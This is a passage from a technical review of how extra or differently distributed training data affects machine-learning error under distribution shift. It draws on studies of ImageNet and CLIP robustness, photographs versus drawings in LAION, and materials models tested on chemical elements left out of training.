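Thirty-six suburban records give a lower error than a million city-centre records, or any other number of them. The curves cross the 15% line at 25 suburban records, where 0.5/√25 is exactly the 10-point gap between the floors. In general, the number of relevant examples needed to beat an unlimited supply of the others is

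$$m=\left(\frac{a}{\text{gap between the floors}}\right)^{1/b}$$

This number rises from 25 to 2,500 if the gap is 1 point instead of 10. It depends even more on the exponent. With the 10-point gap, it would be about a hundred under the steepest power law that Hestness and colleagues measured and about ten billion under the shallowest. A few dozen good examples can therefore beat any quantity of worse ones when the task can be learned from few examples or the floors are far apart. For a task with a shallow learning curve, the large, less relevant dataset may be the only practical way to get near even that dataset's floor.

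A project with both source and target data can train on both and decide how much weight to give each. Ben-David and colleagues extended their bound to this case and looked for the weights that minimize it. For settings close to their review experiment, with 1,600 word features and an estimated distance of 0.715, the best weighting changes abruptly at about 3,130 target examples. Source data should get some weight below that number, if there are enough of them, but none above it, even if the supply is infinite. Because this threshold comes from minimizing an upper bound, the real one could be different.

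*Help Me Help You* (2024) gives a lower bound on the error of any method for linear regression with d features, where the best source model may have excess target error of up to ε₀. In the worst case, the excess target error is at least a constant times the smaller of ε₀ and dσ²/n_T, where n_T is the number of target examples. The bound does not depend on the number of source examples. The proof uses a source whose labels carry no information about how the target differs from it, so a method can learn the difference only from target examples, and it needs as many of them as it would with no source data.

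### How extra data can raise the error

Once a learning curve has reached its floor, adding more data wastes money but does not increase error. Under some conditions, though, target error rises as the training set grows, and a change of distribution is not always the cause.

Canatar and colleagues describe one such rise, which also occurs in-distribution. Suppose a linear model has 100 coefficients and no penalty on large ones, and the noise variance is a tenth of the variance of the true answers. On a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of 1, their formula gives an error of 0.6 with 50 examples, 1.0 with 90, 1.0 with 110, and 0.1 with 200. Near 100 examples, the error reaches an enormous peak. With about as many examples as coefficients, the model can just barely reproduce every label, noise included, and only with extreme coefficients. Further examples average the noise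 out. Correct labels do not always prevent the peak, because any part of the truth the model cannot express acts like noise. The usual remedy is to penalize large coefficients, and Canatar and colleagues show that the right penalty removes the peak entirely.

De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, studied a rise in target error that does not go away with more data. They start with a fixed number of target examples and mix in a growing number from another source, without marking which are which. In their simplest case, each input is a single number. The two target classes are centred on −5 and 5 with a standard deviation of 10, so the right cut-off is 0. In the other source, both classes sit 1.6 higher. The classifier puts its cut-off halfway between the two class averages. With 100 target examples and m source examples, the cut-off is too high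 by 1.6m/(100 + m) on average, and its variance is 100/(100 + m).

| Source examples added to 100 target examples | Squared bias of the cut-off | Variance | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 28 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 1.14 | 0.33 | 1.47 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.09 | 2.21 |
| Unlimited | 2.56 | 0 | 2.56 |

A few source examples help because they reduce variance by more than they add bias. De Silva and colleagues put the best number at 28, and with more than about 64 the classifier does worse than with none. As in the vaccine survey, a large sample gives a very precise estimate of the wrong number. In this example, though, the classes overlap so much that the share of misclassified inputs rises only from 30.9% with no source examples to 31.1% with an unlimited number.

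They found the same pattern with neural networks on small image tasks. When the target task was to tell birds from cats in upright pictures, adding slightly rotated copies kept lowering the error. With pictures rotated by 60 or 135 degrees, the error fell at first and then rose, and at twenty rotated pictures per upright one it was higher than with fewer. But on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, adding pictures from another collection, ImageNet, lowered the error throughout, though more slowly than adding more CIFAR-10 pictures did. The initial benefit shrank or vanished when there were already many target examples, because little variance was left to remove.

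If the project knows which examples come from the source, it can prevent the rise in error by giving them less weight. De Silva and colleagues searched for the best weights and found that the target examples should get nearly all of the weight but never quite all, so even very different source data were of some use. Minimizing Ben-David and colleagues' bound instead leads to the advice to ignore the source. When De Silva and colleagues calculated that bound for their own one-number example, it was too loose to be informative and did not show the dip and rise in the true error. Their weighting method needs a label of origin for every example and a separate set of target examples for tuning the weights. Without the labels of origin, the error still rose after pre-training, adding artificially varied copies of the images, or tuning the training settings on target data.

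In the cases so far, the model learns something false about the target because the extra examples come from elsewhere. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that examples from a single source can also do harm if some of their labels are wrong and the inputs contain many irrelevant features. In their simulation, only one of each input's 300 features determined the right label, and 20% of the training labels were wrong. As the dataset grew, in-distribution accuracy rose but out-of-distribution accuracy fell. When all the labels were correct, both rose as the dataset grew.

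The one useful feature predicts the correct label, so it cannot help a model fit a wrong one. To fit the mislabelled examples, the model has to put weight on irrelevant features that happen to single them out. A larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels, so the model puts weight on more irrelevant features. On new inputs from the training distribution, the effects of these weights largely cancel out, and the model gains more from its better estimate of the useful feature. If the target shifts many irrelevant features against their weights, the effects add up and can change the predicted label.

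Sanyal and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let k be the number of irrelevant features that the model uses, and suppose that their weights are all about the same size and that the inputs lie close to the boundary. If the shift moves each of these features by an average of γ in the harmful direction, with random variation σ, the chance that it flips a given prediction is at least about

$$1-e^{-k\gamma^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

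With a shift of a fifth of σ per feature, this is 63% for 50 irrelevant features and 98% for 200. The shift has to be in a harmful direction. In the simulation, the two accuracies clearly conflicted when the shift was within 45 degrees of the most harmful direction, and the conflict faded as the angle approached 90 degrees.

They looked for the same conflict in real satellite photographs. They made the region a misleading clue to the label, gave half of the training images noisy labels and trained more than 400 networks. Among networks that fitted every noisy label, those with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Among networks that stopped training early or were otherwise prevented from fitting every label, the two accuracies rose together, though the correlation was weaker than with clean labels. These experiments support the proposed mechanism and suggest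 that preventing networks from fitting every noisy label is a simple defence, but they compared different networks on the same data. Only the simulation varied the number of examples, so the evidence that a larger noisy dataset lowers out-of-distribution accuracy comes from a linear model with artificial data.

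## Image recognition: models trained on photographs and tested on drawings

Experiments on real photographs have directly varied the number of training examples. Most use ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 classes. In 2019, researchers built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. People recognize the photographs in both test sets about equally well, but ordinary ImageNet models all score lower on the new one.

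Other test sets keep ImageNet's classes but change the pictures more. ObjectNet shows objects from odd angles and against random backgrounds, ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. The correct label for a drawing of a dog is still "dog", so moving from photographs to drawings is a covariate shift.

### Effective robustness

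A model can score higher than another on a shifted test and still cope less well with the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of a model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points to the shift, while the first loses 5.

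To separate the two effects, they plotted the standard accuracy of 78 ordinary ImageNet models against their accuracy on a shifted test and fitted a line. (They stretched both axes near 0% and 100%, where accuracies would otherwise bunch together.) If β(a) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with standard accuracy a, the *effective robustness* of a model f is

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

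Suppose the line predicts 70% for a model with 80% standard accuracy, and 79% for one with 90%. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of 5 points, and the second has −3 points.

To test the effect of sample size on this measure, Taori and colleagues trained models on random portions of ImageNet, the smallest being a thirty-second of it, or about 40,000 images. Models trained on smaller portions were less accurate on both the standard test and ImageNetV2, but their effective robustness did not change. Reducing the number of classes from 1,000 to as few as 125 did not change it either.

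Models trained on much larger collections from other sources gave mixed results. On ImageNetV2, several models trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points. Two models trained with the same 300 million images from Google had 1.1 and −0.23 points. For the better of these two, the extra data reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5, a small improvement for more than 200 times as many images as ImageNet.

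Taori and colleagues did not rule out a benefit from larger datasets. Their controlled experiment tested nothing larger than ImageNet's 1.2 million images, and they note that larger datasets might start to improve robustness once accuracy on the original distribution is close to its maximum. They also caution that shrinking ImageNet may not accurately imitate how a dataset grows, because they tried only random subsets of its images and classes.

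### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models and to satellite images, wildlife cameras and computer-rendered objects. For most of the shifts, in-distribution accuracy predicted out-of-distribution accuracy almost perfectly. Old methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same linear trend as modern neural networks.

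They also trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of its training images, and tested them on the original test set and a later reproduction of the dataset. Models trained on fewer images did worse on both tests but stayed on the line fitted to models trained on the full set. The result was the same for four other shifts, including satellite images from later years. More images of the same kind therefore improved accuracy on images of another kind, but only by the amount expected from the line.

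Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line appears. Suppose there are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and each picture is a list of d numbers that varies around μy with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the picture by a list of weights θ, which we can take to have length 1, and checks the sign of the result. The chance that the sign is right is Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift multiplies μ by α, moves it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. Applying the same formula to the shifted pictures gives

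$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The product θ·Δ is therefore typically only about 1/√d, so the last term nearly vanishes for a picture with many thousands of numbers. Without that term, the equation is a straight line with slope α/γ, which is the same for every linear classifier, however many examples it was fitted to.

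With a slope of 0.7, which Miller and colleagues used in a simulation, the two accuracies compare as follows:

| In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|
| 70% | 64% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 95% |

When accuracy follows such a line, more data of the same kind can make up for the shift, but only in large amounts. A model needs about 96.6% accuracy on the original pictures to reach 90% on the shifted ones, so its error on the originals has to fall from 10% to 3.4%. That takes more than 20 times as much data under the steepest power law that Hestness and colleagues measured, and millions of times as much under the shallowest.

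The derivation assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the weights. In the noisy-label experiments of Sanyal and colleagues, the harmful shifts pointed against the model's weights on irrelevant features, so the last term did not vanish. The derivation also assumes that the noise keeps the same shape. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, the line explained only 44% of the variation between models, compared with 93% when they added noise in which the pixels varied together as they do in real photographs.

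Data from another source can also lift a model off the line, because it may contain information about the shift. Miller and colleagues tested this with models trained first on ImageNet and then on a more specific task. When recognizing animals in images from wildlife cameras not used in training, these models followed a different line from models trained on camera images alone. On satellite images, they were more accurate but stayed on the same line as models without ImageNet training. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with a new camera angle but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

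### When the two accuracies move in opposite directions

One of Miller and colleagues' exceptions was Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue in which models have to detect tumours. The test images come from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. Models with about 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on images from the new one.

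In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found a pattern in this scatter. They took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one. The differences were small, so they also trained sets of last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other. This produced a wider range of accuracies, and across it accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the familiar ones and then fell. On four of five other datasets, they also found some degree of conflict between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data.

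Their explanation is that the training data contain both features that work everywhere and *shortcuts*, features that predict the answer in the training data but not in the target distribution. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a model can raise its in-distribution accuracy by relying on the grass, but will then do worse on cows on a beach. Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed such conflicts because of the models they compared. When Teney's team pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the downward trends disappeared, leaving only a vertical scatter.

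These results mean that a team using an in-distribution validation set to decide when to stop training may discard the version of its model that would do best on the target. They are weaker evidence about sample size, because Teney and colleagues varied the length of training, the random starting values and the training method, but not the number of examples.

### CLIP and five possible causes of its robustness

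In 2021, OpenAI introduced CLIP, which it had trained on 400 million images and their captions. One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text. Training moves each image's list closer to the list for its own caption and further from the lists for other captions. To classify a picture, a user compares it with texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. CLIP can therefore sort images into ImageNet's classes without training on ImageNet's labels.

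CLIP's accuracy fell by about 6 points between the ImageNet test and ImageNetV2, compared with 12 for most earlier models. It also fell much less than theirs on several other shifts. CLIP differed from earlier models in many ways, and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes of its smaller losses: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of captions in training, the use of text when classifying, and the training objective of matching images with their captions.

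To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet images from the photo site Flickr. They trained one model to match these images with their texts and another to predict their ImageNet labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness on most of the shifted tests, and both had far less than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the image-text model from CLIP's text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

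A second experiment removed most of the language from YFCC, a set of about 15 million Flickr images that does produce robust models. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone. They then used a plain word search to find the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class, and taught the network the classes from those. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, while a CLIP model trained on all the YFCC captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, so most of the robustness came from the images.

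The other two possible causes didn't explain the robustness either. In more than a hundred trials with different wordings of the class descriptions, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and the increase was the same as if the model had sometimes guessed at random. Models trained on ImageNet images with several matching objectives had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution was the main cause.

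They ruled out the number of images without running a new experiment, citing the random subsets used by Taori and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues. Those subsets contained at most about a million images, and CLIP's training set was about 400 times larger. There may therefore still be a benefit that appears only in very large datasets, a possibility Taori and colleagues had raised.

### Mixing web sources

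Fang and colleagues compared only two kinds of training images. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on six sources, with between 5 and 15 million images from each. No source was best on every test set. Images from the stock-photo company Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and images from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, all six sources produced nearly the same line. Carefully curated images from Wikipedia did not necessarily give better results than web images with minimal filtering.

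When Nguyen and colleagues mixed YFCC with images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, the mixture's line fell between those of the two sources, so mixing did not combine their strengths. With the total fixed at 15 million images, changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Using all 30 million images from both sources gave almost the same line as an equal mixture of 15 million.

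For a given accuracy on ImageNet, adding the less suitable source reduced accuracy on sketches. This does not necessarily make the model less accurate on sketches overall, because training on twice as many images may raise its accuracy on both ImageNet and sketches.

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, found that a well-chosen set of training images could match a much larger one. Using only 100 ImageNet classes, they trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on mixtures of labelled ImageNet photographs and web images that seemed to show the same classes. With 2.4 million images, it was about as accurate on shifted tests as a CLIP model that had the same type of image network and was trained on 400 million images.

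| Training images | Approximate number | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | Average accuracy on shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 120,000 | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| The same plus images from LAION | 480,000 | 90.1% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1,200,000 | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| Mixed sources, 100 classes | 1,200,000 | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| Mixed sources with more from YFCC | 2,400,000 | 92.7% | 70.2% |
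| ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | 12,000,000 | 93.9% | 53.8% |

Models trained on the 12 million ImageNet images did better on ImageNet photographs than models trained on 480,000 images from two sources, but worse on the shifted tests. They did worse partly because most of the 12 million show things outside the 100 classes, so the images were less relevant in subject as well as in style.

Feuer and colleagues stress that more data reliably helped. But in their controlled experiments, the larger training sets usually included new sources, so the gains cannot be attributed to quantity alone. They also dispute the idea that nearly all ImageNet models lie on one line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift. Two networks trained on the same 1.2 million images, the older VGG-16 and the newer VOLO, scored 25% and 55% on sketches, a larger gap than their difference in ordinary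 accuracy would predict.

### Similar images or a whole style

CLIP's 400 million training images come from the web and probably include many sketches, perhaps even the test sketches. If CLIP's training distribution makes it robust, this overlap might be the reason.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues used the LAION dataset to test whether CLIP generalizes well mainly because its training images resemble the test images. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model did better on sketches that resembled its training images, recognizing 35% of those with no close counterpart in the training data and up to 69% of those with duplicates.

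They then took about 200 million LAION images, added ImageNet, and removed every image that was more similar to a test sketch than that sketch's nearest neighbour in ImageNet. This removed 8.3 million images, including many that were not near-copies. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, while an ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score about 14%. They concluded that similar images explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage and credited much of the rest to the scale and diversity of its data.

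The same work also contains a striking case of filtering. A subset of 100 million LAION images, chosen for their similarity to six ImageNet test sets, gave about the same accuracy on those tests as 200 million. Because the selection used the test images, it shows that many of the discarded images were irrelevant to these tests, but they may be useful for others. (How much of an image-caption pool is worth discarding also depends on the computing budget.)

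The removal experiment had a gap, which its designers acknowledged. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats and chairs. The model could still use the remaining sketches to learn what sketches look like and photographs to learn what dogs look like.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, closed this gap by removing the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, mainly by whether the picture preserved fine texture. Renditions, here called drawings, included sketches, paintings and clip art. They trained classifiers on most of these labels, set the classifiers to accept only clear cases, and used them to sort the 200 million images. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16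 million drawings. They also ran the classifiers on the training set left after the 2023 removals and found at least 11 million drawings still in it.

The researchers also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets, because some test sets of drawings contained photographs. They then trained CLIP models on four sets of 57 million images each. They used the name LAION-Mix for the sets in which drawings replaced some of the photographs.

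| Training set | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural: photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Mix: 13 million photographs replaced by drawings | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Mix: 16 million photographs replaced by drawings | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random images from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing less than a quarter of the photographs with drawings more than doubled accuracy on drawings and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. The total number of images was the same, so the difference cannot be due to quantity. The last 3 million drawings added only 1.3 points, which helps explain why accuracy had stayed high in 2023. The 2023 training set still contained at least 11 million drawings, nearly as many as the 13 million that were enough here.

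This kind of contamination is harder to detect than copied test images. If a training set contained millions of sketches, none of them in the test set, a search for duplicates would find nothing. But a test on sketches would no longer measure how the model handles an unfamiliar style.

The share of drawings could also explain some of the earlier results. A random subset of a collection has about the same share of drawings as the whole, so models trained on subsets of different sizes would stay on the same line. An equal mixture of YFCC and LAION also has the same share at 15 million images as at 30 million. Confirming this explanation for the mixtures would require counting the drawings in YFCC.

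Drawings in the training data would not explain all of CLIP's robustness. Removing them took away most of the advantage on drawings but left the advantage on unusual photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of difficult photographs called ImageNet-A, the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION images. This may be because LAION's photographs cover more angles, places and lighting conditions than ImageNet's, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test this by removing those conditions one at a time.

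### How far photographs can replace drawings

In a separate comparison, training sets ranged from 4 to 57 million images. At each size, one model was trained only on photographs and another on the same number of random LAION images, of which an estimated 8% to 14% were drawings. On most of the drawing tests, the photograph-only model was about 0.4 times as accurate as the other model at every size. Training on more photographs raised accuracy on drawings, but training on more random images raised it by about the same proportion.

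If the ratio stayed at 0.4 indefinitely, a model trained only on photographs could never exceed 40% accuracy on drawings. If the results instead followed the kind of line Miller and colleagues describe, accuracy on drawings would approach 100% as accuracy on photographs did. The highest average accuracy in this experiment was only about 40%, which is too low to tell which pattern a much better model would follow.

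Photographs were more useful when combined with drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues added increasing numbers of drawings to fixed sets of photographs, and models trained on more photographs needed far fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on drawings. This would be expected if a model can learn the shape of a dog from photographs and the conventions of sketching from sketches of other things. Drawings also slightly improved accuracy on photographs, though the benefit soon levelled off. A small number of drawings still improved accuracy on drawings more than a much larger number of photographs did.

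When the total number of training images was fixed, a mixture with large shares of both photographs and drawings gave the best average result across the two kinds of test. The paper is inconsistent about the best proportions. In the text, they range from one drawing for every three photographs to equal numbers of each, but in a figure caption they range from equal numbers to three drawings for every photograph.

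So a larger sample of the web can help with drawings both because it contains more photographs and because it contains more drawings. More data can also help with rare classes. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models on random subsets of LAION images that matched ImageNet's classes, some of which were far more common than others. As the subsets grew, overall accuracy rose and a class's accuracy depended less on how common the class was. The larger subsets contained more examples of the rare classes, whereas LAION-Natural contained almost no drawings at any size.

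The LAION experiments have several limits. All the CLIP models used the same fairly small image network, and the only shift studied this way was between photographs and drawings. At the strict setting, the classifiers excluded nearly two thirds of the 200 million images from both collections as ambiguous, including pictures that combined photographic and drawn elements. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not balance the objects shown, so some of the benefit of drawings could come from what they depict.

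The experiments are also limited in size. A dataset of 57 million images is only a seventh the size of CLIP's training set, and by 2022 the training set of another image-text model, BASIC, had reached 6.6 billion. Only 16 million clear drawings were available, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues could not test the best mixtures at anything near that scale. They see no sign that their results would change in larger datasets, and the ratio was steady over a fourteenfold range of dataset sizes, which supports their view.

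## Scientific prediction: chemical elements and storms absent from the training data

Databases of crystals allow unusually clean tests of how a model handles a kind of input missing from its training data, because removing every compound of fluorine, for example, only takes a search of the chemical formulas. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had to do a great deal of sorting to remove the drawings from a web collection. Materials scientists need to know how models handle unfamiliar inputs because they want to use them to find materials that nobody has made yet.

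Li, Rubungo and colleagues ran more than 700 of these tests in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024; journal version in *Communications Materials*, 2025). Their models mainly predict a crystal's *formation energy*, the difference in energy between the crystal and its pure elements, which helps show whether the crystal is stable. The models are a fast substitute for slow quantum-mechanical calculations, which provide the correct answers. Leaving fluorine out of the training data is a covariate shift, because the laws of physics are the same for fluorine as for everything else.

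### Leaving out one element at a time

For each test, Li and colleagues held back one group of materials and trained on all the others. A group might be all materials containing a certain element, all materials containing any element from one row or column of the periodic table, or all crystals with a certain kind of symmetry. They skipped groups with fewer than 200 materials. The data came from three public databases: JARVIS with 76,000 entries, the Materials Project with 146,000, and the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD) with about a million.

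The study compared five models. Random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, used 273 hand-designed features of each material. GMP is a neural network that starts from the crystal's electron density. ALIGNN is a graph network, which represents a crystal as atoms joined by bonds. LLM-Prop is a language model that takes a written description of the crystal as input.

The main score was R², which compares a model's squared errors with the spread of the correct answers in the test set:

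$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the test set's average scores 0, and a model that does worse than that scores below 0. In an ordinary in-distribution test on the Materials Project, ALIGNN scored 0.996 and XGBoost 0.979.

The models did well on most of the tests that looked harder. On the Materials Project, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements and XGBoost for 68%, although the training data contained nothing about how the missing element bonds with others. Leaving out a kind of symmetry mattered even less, and ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for every left-out *space group*, the most detailed of the three ways of classifying symmetry. Li and colleagues point out that two crystals in different symmetry classes can be almost identical, because a slight distortion of a cubic lattice is enough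 to change its class.

A score of 0.95 still leaves 5% of the variation unexplained, compared with 0.4% in ALIGNN's ordinary test. If the energies are equally spread out in both test sets, the typical error is about three and a half times as large.

Whether a model can handle a missing element depends on how its input describes elements. ALIGNN and the tree models describe an atom by attributes such as its position in the periodic table and its electronegativity (how strongly it attracts electrons). Bromine then lies between chlorine and iodine, so a model can estimate its behaviour from theirs. LLM-Prop receives only a symbol, and nothing in "Br" shows that it is closer to "Cl" than to "Fe". Li and colleagues suspect that this missing information is why LLM-Prop did worst in most of the tests that left out an element, despite its good in-distribution score. The rent model would have the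 same trouble if its input identified districts only by name. If the input also included each district's distance from the centre, the model could make a reasonable guess about a new one.

Even a small dataset can be enough to make predictions for an element absent from training, if the structures are suitably described. Li and colleagues built a dataset of about 1,200 structures from six neighbouring metals, chromium to copper. XGBoost scored between 0.87 and 0.93 when they left one metal out of the training data, compared with 0.93 in-distribution.

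### Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen

The models failed on a few nonmetals, mainly hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. ALIGNN's R² on the Materials Project was below zero for hydrogen and fluorine. Its predictions for hydrogen compounds were systematically too high but had a correlation of 0.7 with the correct energies. The correlation was 0.9 for oxygen compounds.

Li and colleagues note that a simple linear correction can remove this sort of bias. The best such correction gives an R² equal to the square of the correlation, so it would raise R² to about 0.49 for hydrogen and 0.81 for oxygen, a large improvement but still far below 0.95. A modest number of hydrogen compounds with known energies might be enough to estimate the correction, since it has only two coefficients, but a training set without hydrogen includes no such compounds.

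To find the source of the bias, the researchers trained a second model to predict the first model's errors and examined which features it used. For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, chemical composition mattered much more than crystal structure. The relationship between chemistry and energy that the first model had learned from other elements did not hold for these three.

They then measured whether more data would help. They trained ALIGNN on random portions of the structures without the missing element and tested it both on other structures without that element and on structures with it. The first test serves as an in-distribution control, and its error fell steadily as the training set grew. The results on the missing elements were very different:

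| Left out | Database | Training structures | Error on the left-out materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorine | Materials Project | 100 to 100,000 | Bad at the start, then worse |
| Hydrogen | Materials Project | 100 to 100,000 | Fell, then rose |
| Hydrogen | OQMD | 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Rose fivefold |
| Structures with five or more elements | Both | Same ranges | Fell steadily |

With about 10,000 training structures from OQMD, the errors on hydrogen compounds were centred on zero. As the training set grew, the errors spread out and shifted upwards. This can happen when a misspecified model converges on a curve that fits the training range but is wrong beyond it. Li and colleagues describe the result as overfitting to the training domain and leave its root cause to future work.

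Part of the rise might come from longer training. Li and colleagues set ALIGNN to make 25 passes through the data, so a training set a hundred times larger also means a hundred times as many adjustments to the model. In separate experiments with a fixed training set size, longer training raised the error on the hard elements. For example, when XGBoost was trained without fluorine, its error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds and rose from then on. But longer training is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because Li and colleagues report similar learning curves for their other models, and they set XGBoost to use the same number of trees for every training set.

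They also chose the training settings using in-distribution validation data. Stopping training early might have avoided much of the damage, but choosing when to stop would have required data on some compounds containing the missing element.

### Two senses of "out-of-distribution"

Leaving magnesium out of the training data makes for an easy test, but leaving out oxygen makes for a hard one. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish two senses of out-of-distribution. Test data are *statistically* out-of-distribution if some attribute, such as which elements occur, is distributed differently than in the training data. They are *representationally* out-of-distribution if they lie outside the region that the training data occupy in the model's description of materials. All 700 tests meet the first definition, but most of the test materials do not meet the second.

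A neural network turns each crystal into a long list of numbers before it predicts the energy. Li and colleagues took these lists and used an algorithm called UMAP to place the crystals on a flat map, which keeps crystals with similar lists close together. They then estimated how densely the training data cover each test crystal's position z on the map:

$$\hat p(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(z-z_i)$$

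Here the z_i are the positions of the n training crystals, and K is a bell-shaped function that peaks at zero, so nearby training crystals count most. A test crystal is inside the covered region if this density exceeds 0.001. For XGBoost, which has no such internal lists, the map uses its input features instead.

| Left out | Database | Test structures inside the covered region |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | JARVIS | 76% |
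| Oxygen | JARVIS | 13% |
| Hydrogen | OQMD | 13% |
| Structures with five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% |
| All elements in the fifth row of the periodic table | Materials Project | 93% |

The map also separated good predictions from bad ones within a single test. When oxygen was left out of the training data, R² was close to 0 for the oxygen compounds outside the covered region but above 0.9 for some of those inside it. When hydrogen was left out, R² was 0.8 for the 13% of hydrogen compounds inside the region.

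*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a set of graph networks used to find 2.2 million crystals predicted to be stable. The paper claims that GNoME models "exhibit emergent out-of-distribution capabilities at scale", and gives as an example discoveries among crystals with more than four different elements.

Li and colleagues dispute that this example shows extrapolation. By their measure, 92% of the structures with five or more elements lie inside the region covered by simpler ones, and earlier work had found that boosted trees could predict them too. This makes physical sense because much of what happens among five elements follows from how they interact in smaller combinations. An ability usually counts as emergent only if it appears suddenly above some scale, but the error on these structures fell smoothly as the training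 set grew. That error was even lower than the error on the ordinary test.

The objection changes how to interpret GNoME's success, but more data still improved predictions for five-element crystals. That helps a chemist looking for such crystals whether or not the improvement counts as interpolation. Li and colleagues also tested their own models, not GNoME. Merchant and colleagues' claim also covered new tasks, such as predicting how atoms move through a material, which the five-element test does not assess.

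The density method has limits. Density predicts errors only on average, and some crystals in well-covered regions still had large errors. The cut-off of 0.001 is a choice, and flattening hundreds of dimensions into two can misplace points. The map also depends on the model. If a network did not learn what distinguishes an element, it could place that element's compounds among familiar ones and still predict their energies incorrectly.

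The density of the inputs alone also cannot show which properties a model will predict well. *Probing Feature Representations in ML Models for Materials Discovery* (Dale, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models of energy usually still worked when elements were missing from the training data, unless the data lacked oxides. But models of the band gap, which determines how well a material conducts electricity, failed when the data lacked either iron or oxygen. A map of the crystals' features would look the same for both properties, so it could not show that leaving out iron matters for predicting the band gap but not for predicting energy.

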